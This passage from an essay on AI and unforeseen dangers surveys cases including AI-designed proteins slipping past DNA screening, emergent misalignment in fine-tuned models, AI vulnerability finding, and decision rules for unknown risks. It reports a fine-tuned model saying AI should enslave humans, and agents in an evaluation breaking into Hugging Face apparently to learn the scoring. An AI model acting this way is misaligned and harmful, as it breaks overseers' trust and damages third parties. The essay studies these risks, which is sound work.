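Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, published a much more worrying result in 2022. A conference on chemical and biological weapons control had asked them to speak about how people might misuse their technology. They wrote that they had never thought about this. To find out what was possible, they had one of their programs search for toxic molecules.

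*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer-aided cancer drug design, describes how a drug-design program, redirected to look for toxic molecules, generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the program predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested the new structures, so it is unknown whether the program found any new poisons. The experiment did show how easily somebody could redirect such a program.

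Chemical weapons were already a known danger, and the conference organisers had connected them with this software, but people who had worked with the software for years had not. Whether anyone foresees a danger can depend on who happens to ask about it, and the profession that could cause a danger may not have listed it even if another profession has.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are requesting something dangerous. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker examined this software while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They used AI to write altered versions of a toxic protein and sent the sequences to four companies. Nearly all of them passed the screening.

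The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science*. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and found that screening software could not detect them reliably. They did this entirely in computer simulation, so the study did not establish that the variants would work. The team spent ten months developing and distributing a patch before publishing. The patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

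In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says that he and Wittmann wanted to find out whether AI design tools could evade the screening. They had therefore described the danger before any AI produced the variants that demonstrated it. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024) also reported, more than a year before their findings were published, that scientists and security experts feared terrorists or criminals might abuse these tools.

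In this case, an entry on a list also did some good. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that the patched software is effective against widely used design programs. They cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that those programs may be unable to make a variant that both works and escapes the patched software. The software compares orders with known sequences, so it would fail against working proteins that barely resemble anything known. Present programs seem largely unable to design such proteins, and the researchers are urging others to develop a different kind of screening before that changes.

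Experts have been less successful at judging how soon AI would gain a particular ability. *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-enabled pathogens, quotes an April 2025 report in which the US National Academies said that existing AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism "such as a virus" from scratch. In September 2025 other researchers published the first viable genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. The academies' statement may have been true when they made it, and the new genomes closely resemble natural ones and can be detected by existing screening. Still, a planner who expected the limit to last a few years would have been wrong within five months. The academies had certainly imagined that AI might do this, since their report mentioned it as something AI could not yet do.

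### A side effect that surprised specialists

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues describe a danger they found without looking for one. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security holes. They expected this to affect how the model wrote code. But when they asked it ordinary questions about other subjects, it sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o did this in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions. This hardly happened when the training examples showed a user requesting insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

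Before publishing, the group gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real one, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the group, reported that the researchers found the real result highly surprising. Of the cases here, this one has the best evidence that specialists did not foresee the result, because most other accounts of surprise rely on what people remembered afterwards.

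However, the survey could show only that specialists thought the result unlikely, not whether they would have thought of it unprompted, because they had to read a description of the result to rate it. AI safety researchers had worried for years that training might give a system goals its developers did not intend. That worry covers this result in a general way, but it would not have led a developer to be careful with a few thousand pieces of bad code.

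Experts still only partly understand the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports, in its survey of the research, that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports can all cause it, and that it appears in three families of models. A model can become misaligned in open conversation but still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a test that uses only such requests might miss the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. That would be useful for testing, but it does not explain why narrow training changes a model's behaviour so widely.

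No one has linked a real-world injury to the effect, though a company could produce it by accident. The effect supports the premise that many dangers remain undiscovered. It gives little support to the premise that a machine would find them, because people, not the model, discovered the effect.

### Old flaws in well-tested software

Computer security is a more direct test of what a machine can find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, for 16 years, missed by human reviewers and by automated tools that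 feed a program millions of random files to see whether it crashes.

The results were new to the people responsible for the software, but they were of a familiar kind, since programmers have searched for security flaws for decades. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

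The rule of three can turn this into a rough limit. If the 271 flaws were independent draws and none belonged to a new class, the chance that the next one would is probably below

3/271 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. Flaws in one browser are not really independent, and the limit applies to this model and this software. It is also not as reassuring as it sounds, since at a rate of 1.1% a search that found ten thousand flaws would include about 110 of a new class. But it does show what a record of machine discoveries could look like, and so far this one suggests a machine that searches familiar ground better than people do.

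Experts have mostly been able to understand and confirm what the model found. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them.

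Some specialists doubt that the model was much of an advance. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that the company withholds the details others need to judge the model, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, it found only one minor flaw, and four of its other reports were false alarms. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's project also brought a surge in spending on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. It concludes that Mythos is much better at exploiting flaws, but that its improvement in finding them is unclear. The dispute is mostly about which model to credit, and either way a machine found flaws that skilled people had missed for decades.

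AI models' growing ability to attack software is better evidence that people failed to foresee what these systems could do. In one test on flaws that Firefox had already patched, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this and that the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask for an attack in the evening and have one by morning. Someone misusing such a model might therefore need little expertise, at least to attack software.

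The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

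Finding a flaw can help attackers or defenders, but defenders still have to repair it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The flaws were old and understandable, but the company reported them so quickly that some maintainers couldn't keep up and asked it to slow down. Thirty years of slow discovery had not created this problem.

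In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation caused actual harm when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation would be scored.

### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics is a good place to check whether a result is new, though people can still get this wrong. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. The website Weil relied on listed the problems as open only because its maintainer, Thomas Bloom, did not know of those papers.

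OpenAI's next set of ten, announced in August 2026, held up better. Its model Astra produced the results with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the original problem, and none of the ten had been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced them. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the model's success rate is unknown, because the company did not reveal how many other problems it had failed to solve.

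For Epoch AI's benchmark, Bloom picked 68 of the 652 open Erdős problems, choosing those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. It failed on all the others, most of which it had tried two to five times.

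Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. People had tried and failed to solve these problems for years, so the results are good evidence that machines can now find things that organised human research has missed.

The results on Erdős problems are weaker evidence about things that nobody has thought to look for, such as a danger that no one has described. Erdős or his colleagues had already written the questions down, and everyone knew that each statement was provable, disprovable or perhaps undecidable.

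Good questions may still be scarcer than the ability to answer them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that two other models also proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, once people knew to ask. He thinks the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work. If he is right, existing systems may already be able to reach some results that nobody has requested. Some of these could be harmful, and a test that asks only about known dangers would not reveal them.

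It is partly an open question whether mathematicians can understand the new proofs. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to build up an advanced result that the prose version could cite. So a very long formal proof can contain an idea that people can follow. But Lean would also accept a correct proof that contained no such idea, and people would then know that the statement was true without knowing why.

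None of these proofs has hurt anyone. One of the August results is relevant to lattice cryptography, a family of methods behind some of the newest encryption standards. That connection doesn't mean the result weakens any encryption, but it illustrates how a discovery in pure mathematics could affect security almost at once, because it wouldn't need the laboratories and factories that would delay a physical weapon.

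### Forecasting a capability and imagining a danger

People can fail to foresee a machine's discovery in two ways. They may have thought of the possibility but expected it later or considered it improbable, which is a failure to forecast a capability. Or they may never have thought of it, which is a failure to imagine a danger, and only this second failure is unawareness.

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In the 2022 tournament that also produced the extinction estimates, participants predicted how well AI would do on several tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters gave the results AI achieved on three other tests chances of 9.3%, 7.2%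 and 20.1%, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all of them would have been

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. The same calculation for the experts gives about 1 in 500. But a single burst of progress could have produced all four results, so they amount to something closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The forecasters were also not wrong in the same direction about everything, since they expected too much progress in climate technology.

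Even organisations that measure AI closely have underestimated how fast it improves. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two models then substantially exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

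These are all failures to forecast. A forecasting question has to describe an event before anyone can give it a probability, so no tournament of this kind could have revealed a failure to imagine an event. The individual cases are more informative about failures of imagination.

| Case | New to people? | Had anyone foreseen the kind? | Understood afterwards? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Almost never played | Yes | Yes | None |
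| Digital evolution | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Lost files, spoiled experiments |
| Toxic molecules | New structures, never tested | Yes, but not by the company | Only as predictions | Made possible, if the predictions are right |
| Redesigned proteins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Made possible, then largely patched |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Only in general terms | Partly | None known |
| Software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Followed in July 2026, at Hugging Face |
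| Erdős problems | Yes | Somebody had posed every question | Mathematicians are still working on it | None |

Machines have repeatedly found particular things that people missed, which supports a modest version of the second premise. None of these cases clearly introduced a kind of danger that nobody had described, although emergent misalignment came close. A sceptic can fairly say that people's lists of dangers have so far covered what machines have found, at least in outline.

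Planners can list a danger and still be unprepared for it. The entries that covered emergent misalignment and mirror bacteria were too vague to act on. An entry is also of little use if everyone expects the danger to arrive ten years later than it does. An organisation that gave a capability a 2% chance of arriving by a certain year would probably not have spent much on preparing for it. Better forecasting could fix some of this, but it would not add any dangers to the list.

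### Reasoning from weaker systems to stronger ones

The table is limited evidence that a superintelligence's discoveries will also be understandable and of a familiar kind, partly because a result becomes a well-known surprise when somebody notices it and can tell that it works. If a machine proposed something that no expert could follow, experts would probably dismiss it as an error, much as the AlphaZero researchers had to discard every concept that their student program failed to learn. The entries under "Understood afterwards?" may therefore overstate how often people come to understand what these systems find.

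The cases also come mainly from fields where answers are easy to check. A game of Go has a winner, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a program either crashes or doesn't. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on one class of software flaw partly because it is particularly easy to verify. A system can try thousands of ideas in these fields and keep the ones that succeed. Nobody can check a new pathogen or an untried kind of machine as easily, which is why the toxic molecules remain predictions. Success with software and mathematics may therefore lead people to expect AI discoveries in the physical world too soon.

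People also chose what to look for in almost every search, such as flaws, proofs, toxic molecules or a faster creature. A system that chose its own questions might find different kinds of things, and these cases offer little evidence about what those would be.

No machine has yet found a wholly new kind of danger. This is the sceptic's best point, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Human experts who search a field for a year rarely find one either, so a machine working at roughly their level would be expected to do no better, whether or not a superintelligence could. Suppose somebody thinks that today's systems had a 95% chance of finding nothing of a new kind if superintelligence will stay within familiar categories, and a 90% chance if it will not. Seeing nothing then favours the first view by only 95 to 90. If they began at even odds, this would raise their confidence in the first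 view to only about 51%.

Evidence from a range of AI systems would be more useful than an assessment of present ones alone. Specialists could sort the discoveries of each new generation of models, without knowing which model made them, and check whether the share that fits no existing category is rising. Even a clear trend would cover only systems up to the most capable one tested, and it would leave out any discovery the specialists could not recognise as one.

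## How to weigh a danger that nobody can describe

People cannot learn what a superintelligence would discover by studying what machines have already discovered. Planners still have to decide how much effort to devote to dangers missing from their lists. The standard method is to calculate expected value, which requires a description of each possible outcome and its probability. Philosophers and economists have tried to extend this method to outcomes that nobody can describe, or to replace it with a rule that needs less information.

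### Where expected value stalls

To calculate the expected value of an option, a planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) use a simplified example from Australian conservation to show how this can go wrong. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can keep pulling up the plants by hand, or she can release a moth that may eat them. She worries that it might leave the cactus alone, but she hasn't thought of the possibility that it might eat native plants.

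Suppose, to invent some numbers, that she gives a probability of 0.6 to outcome A, in which the moths eat the cactus and nothing else, and values it at 100. She gives 0.4 to outcome B, in which the moths die out and she has wasted her money, and values it at −10. If pulling up plants by hand is worth 0, the expected value of releasing the moth is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−10) = 56,

so she releases it. Her arithmetic is correct, but she cannot tell from it that an outcome is missing. The real moth did eradicate the cactus in the 1920s, but some other animals that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly.

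A catch-all entry for "something else" would complete the list, but it needs a probability and a value too. Published estimates of the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe within a century run from 0.1% to about 3%. If such a catastrophe would kill between one billion and eight billion people, the expected number of deaths ranges from one million to about 270 million, which is wide enough for a planner to justify almost any budget.

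The task is easier if the planner only has to compare two options. Let q₁ be the probability of an unforeseen catastrophe if somebody builds a superintelligence soon, q₂ the probability if nobody does, and D the average harm, which for simplicity is the same either way. The unforeseen part then changes the comparison by

(q₁ − q₂) × D.

A danger that is equally likely under both options doesn't affect the choice between them, however terrible it is. The planner therefore needs to know only whether the unknown is more dangerous under one option than the other, not how dangerous it is overall. If a superintelligence could invent new dangers, that raises q₁, the probability of an unforeseen disaster if one is built. But q₂, the probability if none is built, includes disasters that a superintelligence would have prevented, so it is debatable which probability is larger.

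### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose a colleague now tells the conservationist about outcome C, in which the moths eat native plants. She has to give C some probability, and it has to come from A and B. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, new evidence rules some possibilities out, and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe the opposite process, in which a new possibility appears and the probabilities of the old ones fall in proportion. If C gets 0.2, the old possibilities share the remaining 0.8:

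A: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

A is still one and a half times as likely as B. If she values the loss of native plants at −400, the expected value of releasing the moth is now

0.48 × 100 + 0.32 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−400) = −35.2,

so she should go back to pulling up cactuses by hand. Her view of A compared with B has not changed, but the decision has.

The theory behind the rule also distinguishes several kinds of surprise. Karni and Vierø define a state of the world as a statement of which consequence would follow from each possible act. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2², or four, states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3², or nine, five of which are new. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four original states in two, making eight.

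A danger can be unforeseen because the consequence is new, because the act is new, or because nobody has linked the two. For Europeans after Columbus, syphilis was a new consequence of a familiar act. The nuclear chain reaction was a new act, though people already knew about the electricity and explosions it could produce. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, only the link was unknown. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. A list that included both bowls of water and yellow fever would not have helped, because nobody had connected them.

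Steele and Stefánsson accept that the proportional rule may hold in the restricted setting Karni and Vierø studied, but deny that rationality requires it in general. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This innocent explanation for what you saw should make an affair less likely relative to friendship, whereas the proportional rule would leave their relative likelihood unchanged.

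A defender of the rule could answer that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party, so you haven't changed your view of the same two possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it does seem a lot to accept just to keep the rule. The same problem arises with dangers. Before 1982, a planner in a neutral country might have thought it three times as likely that the country would have enough food after a distant nuclear war as that it would starve. Nuclear winter was a new reason to expect starvation, so a planner who kept that ratio after hearing about it would have made a mistake.

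The rule works best when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. Even then, it does not determine how much probability the new one should get, so the 0.2 for native plants was an assumption. Nobody can apply the rule to an unforeseen danger, because somebody has to think of the danger first.

Karni and Vierø (2016) extended the theory to people who expect to learn of things they cannot yet imagine. From a person's choices, they derive how likely the person thinks it is that an unknown consequence will be discovered, and how good or bad they expect it to be, although the consequence may not exist. This shows that someone can take the unknown into account consistently. But the numbers come from the person's own behaviour, so a reckless planner and a timid one could both be consistent and still disagree enormously about how much to spend.

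### What people can know about "something else"

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could have good grounds for giving a catch-all a probability. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of its "utter intractability". A physicist in the 1890s, for example, could check how well each of two theories fitted the evidence, but could not check a theory that nobody had written down.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can have evidence about a possibility without being able to describe it. She imagines someone who has received a wrapped book and has only ever heard of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has a good reason to think it is probably neither. Likewise, physicists who know how many past theories their predecessors abandoned have a reason to expect that a theory nobody has formulated will replace the current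 ones. And a clear description does not guarantee a reliable probability, since a recipient who knows nothing about the friend's taste cannot say whether a novel is likelier than poems.

Steele and Stefánsson instead question whether "everything else" is a coherent idea for someone who has no access to the full set of possibilities. But they allow a more modest catch-all for the possibilities that a person suspects she has left out. They think people can predict that they will become aware of more possibilities without being able to predict what those will be. They discuss proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Supporters of these proposals admit that nobody can foresee all the consequences of doing this worldwide.

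The modest version is enough for planning. Someone deciding whether to reflect sunlight away from the Earth can ask whether anyone has done anything similar, how well scientists understand the atmosphere and whether people could reverse the effects. The answers are evidence about the missing possibilities as a group. They justify giving the catch-all more probability for a worldwide experiment than for a new bus timetable, and presumably more for a superintelligence than for either. But they can't support a precise figure, because the record of surprises comes from human inventions and a superintelligence would look for inventions differently.

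### How far to trust a reassuring estimate

The possibility of missing something also matters when experts have calculated that a danger is negligible. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe. Its full probability is

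P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed),

where P(X | sound) is the probability of the catastrophe if the reasoning is sound, and P(X | flawed) is its probability if the reasoning contains a serious mistake.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The report looks careful, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the risk would be only one in a thousand. The total is

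0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If the report had put the risk at one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Once an estimate is that low, making it lower barely matters unless the reasoning also becomes more reliable.

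A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish mistakes in the calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. The physicists who underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb used a model that left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, relied on a theory that left out radioactivity. His estimate was about a hundred times too low because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

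Some people feared that a particle collider in the United States might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far above the estimated risk.

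The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had run for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. A flaw in a safety argument therefore shows that people had less reason for confidence than they thought, not that the thing was dangerous.

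Physicists have sometimes given much lower figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. A figure that small would reassure only someone equally confident in the physics behind it.

Adding an independent argument helps more than getting a smaller risk estimate from an existing one. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With the other figures from the example, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But two teams of experts are not independent when it comes to a danger that nobody has thought of. Two physicists in Kelvin's time could have used different methods and both left out radioactivity,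 because neither had heard of it.

For superintelligence, the formula mainly undermines claims of near-perfect safety. A developer might argue that the chance of disaster is one in a billion because its system cannot carry out any threat on a list. That reasoning is flawed if the list is incomplete, and the chance of that is certainly more than one in a billion. The formula hardly changes a moderate estimate, so somebody who puts the risk at 10% might raise it to 10.001%. It lowers very high estimates, because an argument that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could also be flawed.

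### Precaution in the face of catastrophe

Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle when dealing with poorly understood harms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under the much stronger catastrophic form of the principle, people should prevent any activity that might cause a catastrophe, however small or uncertain the chance. This form is appealing for unforeseen dangers because people can apply it without knowing a probability.

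Critics object that the strong form forbids everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argued that regulation, inaction and everything in between carry risks. Building a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Not building one might also lead to catastrophe, if only a superintelligence could have stopped a pandemic. A ban might cause a war between the states that enforce it and those that defy it. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, the principle rules out all these options and can't help anyone choose between them.

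Sunstein kept a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, regulators should identify the worst outcome of each option and favour the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He also wanted them to weigh the burdens of precautions and the new risks they create, so that regulators would not have to avoid the worst case regardless of the consequences.

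Maximin works well enough when people can describe the worst cases. But if every option could also lead to something nobody has foreseen, including extinction, then all the options have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. A regulator would then have to argue that extinction is more likely under one option than another. That requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

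The philosopher Daniel Steel answered the objection differently in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He holds that anyone who applies the principle must specify how serious a harm has to be, how much evidence is needed and what precaution should follow. They must then judge the precaution by the same standards. If those standards would rule out the precaution too, the principle has been set up badly. Among the precautions that pass, people should choose the effective one with the fewest drawbacks.

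Suppose the principle applies only to activities that could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. It would then apply to selling the DNA of a deadly virus to anonymous customers, but not to checking their orders, since nobody has described a plausible way for the checks to kill millions. The principle would therefore recommend the checks without also forbidding them, which avoids the paralysis.

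An unforeseen danger cannot meet this standard, because nobody can say how it would work. One could relax the standard to accept general evidence about the source of the danger, such as good reasons to think that a system could invent weapons beyond human knowledge. But people who want to build the system could then use the same kind of evidence to argue that it would stop dangers nobody has foreseen. Steel's approach would then require both sides to present their evidence. That is more useful than a rule that forbids everything, but people would still have to judge which evidence is stronger.

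### Whether unforeseen benefits cancel unforeseen dangers

If a superintelligence could make terrible discoveries that nobody has foreseen, it could also make wonderful ones. Some people conclude that a planner who knows nothing about either should treat them as equal and decide based on what people can describe. In the formula for comparing options, this means setting the unforeseen part to zero.

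Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why nobody should worry about dropping a pencil. Dropping it might conceivably destroy the world, but so might holding on to it, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. This argument is convincing for pencils but less so for a machine built to discover things, because people have specific reasons to expect large effects from it.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, rejects the assumption that unknown considerations cancel out. He argues that the considerations people have thought of are a biased sample. People who like to act may more easily think of reasons why acting would help, and a community may keep returning to its founders' ideas. Discovering a new reason for pessimism may be evidence that more remain undiscovered, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.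 Assuming that the undiscovered considerations balance exactly would therefore be as arbitrary as any other precise guess.

DiGiovanni proposes using a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and counting one option as better than another only if it does better under every set of probabilities in the range. His example is work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Using figures he says he made up, he supposes that this work could lower the probability of a permanent AI takeover by as much as two percentage points or raise it by as much as one, perhaps by making companies complacent. Because the range includes both improvement and harm, and other effects are at least as uncertain, he concludes that someone who wants to benefit all beings impartially should suspend judgment about whether the work is good overall.

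If he is right, people cannot dismiss unforeseen dangers by saying that unforeseen benefits cancel them out. They also cannot use those dangers as a reason against superintelligence, because the benefits might be larger. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, explains that the argument applies only to impartial altruism, so it does not imply that nothing people do matters.

Critics reply that the argument would make ordinary decisions impossible too, since nobody can list every way in which eating a sandwich might turn out badly. DiGiovanni answers that people understand everyday situations well enough that the missing possibilities don't change the choice. Critics also point out that you can expect two hidden piles of stones to weigh the same on average without thinking they are exactly equal. If you then learn that somebody added a pebble to one pile, you have a slight reason to bet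 that it is the heavier one. On this view, a small piece of evidence can settle a decision even when most of the relevant facts are unknown.

The critics seem right that a planner can be unsure whether a project's unforeseen effects will be good or bad overall and still have a best guess. But that guess need not be zero. If there is evidence that the project could produce unforeseen dangers, the possibility of unforeseen benefits does not cancel it. The planner has to look for comparable evidence of benefits and cannot assume that it exists.

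The kind of benefit matters too. Suppose that one unforeseen invention in a hundred would kill everybody. The chance of surviving a hundred such inventions is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%, however good the other ninety-nine are. A cure for ageing would be an enormous benefit but would not raise this figure. A method that detected any new pathogen might, if people had it in time. For somebody whose priority is survival, only protective discoveries can cancel dangerous ones. Somebody who puts more weight on the people whom other discoveries would save, or on the costs of delay, may accept a lower chance of survival in return.

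### Whether anyone can test for an undescribed danger

Another objection is that a claim about an undescribed danger is empty because no observation could count against it. If no disaster happens, a believer can always say that it has not happened yet. If every danger on a list turns out to be harmless, the believer can say that the real danger was not on the list. On this view, such a claim should have no influence on policy.

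This is a good objection to anyone who is certain that an unknown catastrophe is coming. But someone who claims that lists of dangers are incomplete can predict how often a danger will fit no entry. Ord and colleagues recommend testing risk estimates for rare disasters against smaller, more common disasters. Reviewers could check AI incidents against a list of categories fixed beforehand, just as specialists could sort machines' discoveries.

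Suppose a forecaster predicts that 10% of next year's serious AI incidents will fit no category on the list. If there are 50 incidents and all of them fit, the forecaster has done badly. Assuming the incidents are independent, the chance of this result at a true rate of 10% would be

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. The categories would have to be specific enough to fail, because no incident could ever fall outside "an AI does something harmful". The test would also reveal little about a superintelligence, but the opposite claim, that people have already listed every danger that matters, would be just as hard to test.

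*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that instead of well-tested probabilities, risk managers often have only imprecise and contested expert judgments, and have to use them whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on.

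The comparison supports acting on rough probabilities, but it doesn't show that people should act on dangers nobody can describe. The *Challenger* engineers could describe the danger because they knew that cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Their managers could have postponed the launch until a warmer day. A warning that doesn't explain how the harm would happen gives people much less idea of what to change, even if they believe it.

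### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If the possible harm is large enough, a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The victim doubts the promise, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make up for the doubt. Similarly, someone could claim that an experiment has a one in 10²⁰ chance of causing 10⁴⁰ deaths across the future of the universe. The expected number of deaths would be 10²⁰, more than ten billion times the present population of the Earth. If such calculations decided policy, people could get any policy they wanted by inventing a large enough number.

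*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That is a fair answer about AI risk as a whole, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the unforeseen part. The published estimates rest on judgment, so they won't persuade a sceptic who puts the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe at one in a trillion.

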